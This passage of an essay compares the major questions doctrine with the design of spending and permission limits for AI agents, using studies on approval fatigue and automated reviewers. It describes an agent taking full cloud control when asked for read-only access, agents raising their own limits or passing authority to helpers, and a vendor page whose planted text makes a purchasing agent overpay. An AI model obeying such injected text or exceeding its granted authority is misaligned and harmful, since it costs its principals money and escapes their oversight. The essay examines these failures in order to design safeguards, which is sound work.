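A severity grade can also replace a dollar amount. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study of the company's coding agent in which a model graded sessions on two scales from 0 to 10. One measured how severe the harm was, from overwriting a scratch file to leaking a company's entire source code. The other measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action. These scales are close to the two halves of the borrowed rule.

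### Lessons from the cases

In *Utility Air*, Justice Scalia measured EPA's claim by its widest use, and an agent's standing permissions should be measured the same way. Anthropic describes an agent that was asked to set up read-only access to billing data and chose a role with full control of the cloud account. Granting the role would have cost nothing that day, but its widest use could have cost the whole business. Likewise, a saved card with a $5,000 monthly limit should count as a $5,000 permission, even if the first purchase is a $12 cable.

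A principal can limit an agent's power, which EPA could not do to its own by tailoring the statute's thresholds. For example, Fernhill can issue a single-use credential, and the payment amount then measures all the power the agent has been given.

The industry's estimate of the Clean Power Plan's cost was six to ten times EPA's, so a limit should also specify whose estimate counts. If an agent estimates the cost to customers itself, a low guess can let it skip asking for sign-off, even if the guess is an honest error. In an example from Darapaneni and colleagues, the seller corrupts the evidence. A manufacturer's agent is allowed to place orders of up to 50,000 rupees each. One vendor's web page contains text telling the reader to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable, and the agent obeys. It then pays 20 percent above the market price forty times before the monthly review.

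If every order were at the cap, the overcharge would be about 8,300 rupees an order and 333,000 in total, and the cap would never trigger a request. The agent got its information about the market from the party that profited. Fernhill's software should take prices from signed orders and customers' costs from the billing system, and each request should name the source of its figure.

The choice of period could change the cost of the contractor wage rule tenfold, and it determines whether Fernhill's subscription costs $90, $1,080 or $5,400. A limit on contracts should therefore cover the whole term, including automatic renewals. A spending limit that resets each calendar month would let the agent place thirteen parts orders in the last days of September and thirteen more in early October, spending $3,900 without asking. A running total over the previous 30 days would prevent this.

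An agent should not be able to raise its own limit, just as EPA could not rewrite the statute's numbers. The multiple of precedent can easily let an agent do this if the software treats any payment that nobody objected to as approved, because each purchase can then double the limit. Starting from $150, eight purchases would raise the limit to $38,400 without the agent ever asking. The rental aid figure from the eviction case became a benchmark in much the same way.

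Even real approvals are weak precedents. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeatedly clicking "allow" may reflect "habit, fatigue, or a need to keep moving" and is not consent to future decisions.

Agents can also widen their authority by sharing it. If Fernhill's agent starts five helpers and gives each the same $1,000 limit, they can commit $5,000 at once. Darapaneni and colleagues recommend that authority never grow as it passes down a chain. They also calculate that if each agent loses 3 percent of what the principal intended, a chain of five loses about 14 percent and a chain of ten about 26 percent. The helpers should draw on one shared budget that only the principal can change, through a system the agents cannot edit.

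### Where the analogy fails

Fernhill's manager can answer a request in minutes, but an agency that needs clearer authority has to wait for a new statute, which may take years or never come. Under the formula, agencies would rarely ask because the wait is so long. The doctrine still requires them to ask because, in Gorsuch's view, its purpose is to keep lawmaking with Congress, whatever the consequences. The Constitution doesn't stop a firm's owner from handing every decision to an agent. The owner's reasons for a limit are practical, so the limit should change when the agent becomes more reliable or the requests become a nuisance.

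The two rules also differ in who applies them. A court hears both sides and has no stake in the agency's programme. An agent without an outside check has to judge its own authority before it acts, and models seem to judge more cautiously than they behave. Pochampally showed ten models a proposed action and asked for a decision, then gave them the same scenarios as tasks to carry out with tools. All ten asked for permission less often when acting. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's rate fell from 47.5 to 4.2 percent. The reason for the drop is unclear because the two settings differed in several ways. Still, a firm should not assume that an agent which gives careful answers about permission will ask for permission when it acts.

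How often someone is asked to decide also matters. The Supreme Court has decided about a dozen major questions cases in three decades, and its justices read hundreds of pages about each, while Fernhill's manager might get a dozen requests in a morning.

### Requests that nobody reads

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* defines approval fatigue as the point where people "stop paying close attention to what they're approving". A dollar limit that is too low can cause approval fatigue, and then requiring sign-off no longer protects anyone.

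Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97 percent of its permission prompts. That figure alone is weak evidence, since most of the commands are probably harmless. But the same users reject 39 percent of the agent's plans, so they can refuse what it proposes.

An experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026 is better evidence. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers to do coding work, and partway through each session it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Testers caught about 17 percent of the commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. An automated reviewer blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

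Anthropic was promoting that reviewer as the new default, and the testers were not working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful. Smaller independent studies found the same habit. In a 16-person study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) found that only three participants read permission prompts carefully and that thirteen used "Always Allow" to make them go away. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files, and in 80 of them the user had let actions go ahead without review.

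Inattention changes the threshold. If a reviewer catches only a fraction d of unwanted actions, a request is worthwhile when

d × p × L > c.

If p is 1 percent and c is $10, the $1,000 threshold rises to about $5,900 when the catch rate is 17 percent and to $20,000 when it is 5 percent. A lower limit can protect the firm less than a higher one, because it produces more requests and the catch rate falls as requests increase.

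Suppose Fernhill's agent makes a hundred payments of $200 and five of $10,000 in a month, and 1 percent of each kind are unwanted. A $100 limit sends all 105 to the manager. If she catches 5 percent of the unwanted ones, she prevents an expected loss of $35, but the requests cost $1,050 at $10 each. A $1,000 limit sends her only the five large payments. If she catches 17 percent of the unwanted ones, she prevents an expected loss of $85, and the requests cost $50. These catch rates come from reviews of dangerous computer commands, and a manager might do better with invoices, but the higher limit is better under a wide range of rates.

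Sending fewer requests is not enough, though. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day. The agent took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked. One group was asked to approve each action, another relied on an automated reviewer, and a third wrote rules in advance for four kinds of consequence, such as spending money. Each rule could say "allow", "ask" or "never".

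The people who wrote rules saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, but they let through about 60 percent of the unrequested actions, compared with about 40 percent for people who were asked to approve each action. Of the 140 rules, 114 were set to "ask", and participants approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went through when the prompt appeared. Yan calls the difficulty "semantic, not numerical", because users have to recognize a consequence behind a technical name.

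The content of the request therefore matters as much as its frequency. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside it. A manager who sees a $150 order for parts has no reason to refuse it unless the request also tells her that it is the fourteenth such order in a month and brings the total to $2,100.

The agent could also ask once about a whole plan, which *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists among the ways to reduce fatigue. It would propose forty orders totaling $6,000, and the manager would approve or refuse them together. The 39 percent rejection rate suggests that people do read plans, though plans also give them more to disagree with.

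### A crude limit among other safeguards

A fixed limit performs poorly in the Fernhill table but is still worth having, mainly because it fails in different cases from the other safeguards. A second check adds little if it misses the same things as the first. In Anthropic's experiment, for example, human testers caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the automated reviewer missed, so the two together would still have missed 110.

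A spending cap does not depend on anyone's judgment of the situation. The vendor's web page that misled the manufacturer's agent could also mislead an automated reviewer, but it could not change the sum of the orders. A cap on the monthly total would have stopped the purchases partway through, before anyone noticed the fraud. This would have limited the loss, though it would not have recovered the money already spent.

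Written limits also suit current models better than open-ended judgement. Pochampally tested three models on cases where a stated policy settled whether to ask, and they scored between 97 and 100 percent in balanced accuracy. They were much less consistent when the instruction was ambiguous. Even so, Fernhill should also enforce the cap in its payment system.

The other safeguards can then be narrow. Fernhill could require sign-off for every permanent deletion and every change to what customers pay, however small. For a few actions, a firm may want no exceptions. Anthropic's reviewer, for example, is designed never to approve sending a user's secrets outside. A user who wants to do that has to run the command personally or leave the automated mode.

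Under these rules, with a 30-day cap of $2,000 per supplier and a check on the full term of contracts, the agent would ask Fernhill's manager about four of the six actions: the parts, the subscription, the courier setting and the letters. It would go ahead with the van and the beans on the orders already given. It could still waste up to $2,000 with any one supplier before anyone noticed, and could do the same with as many as twenty suppliers before the $40,000 budget stopped it.
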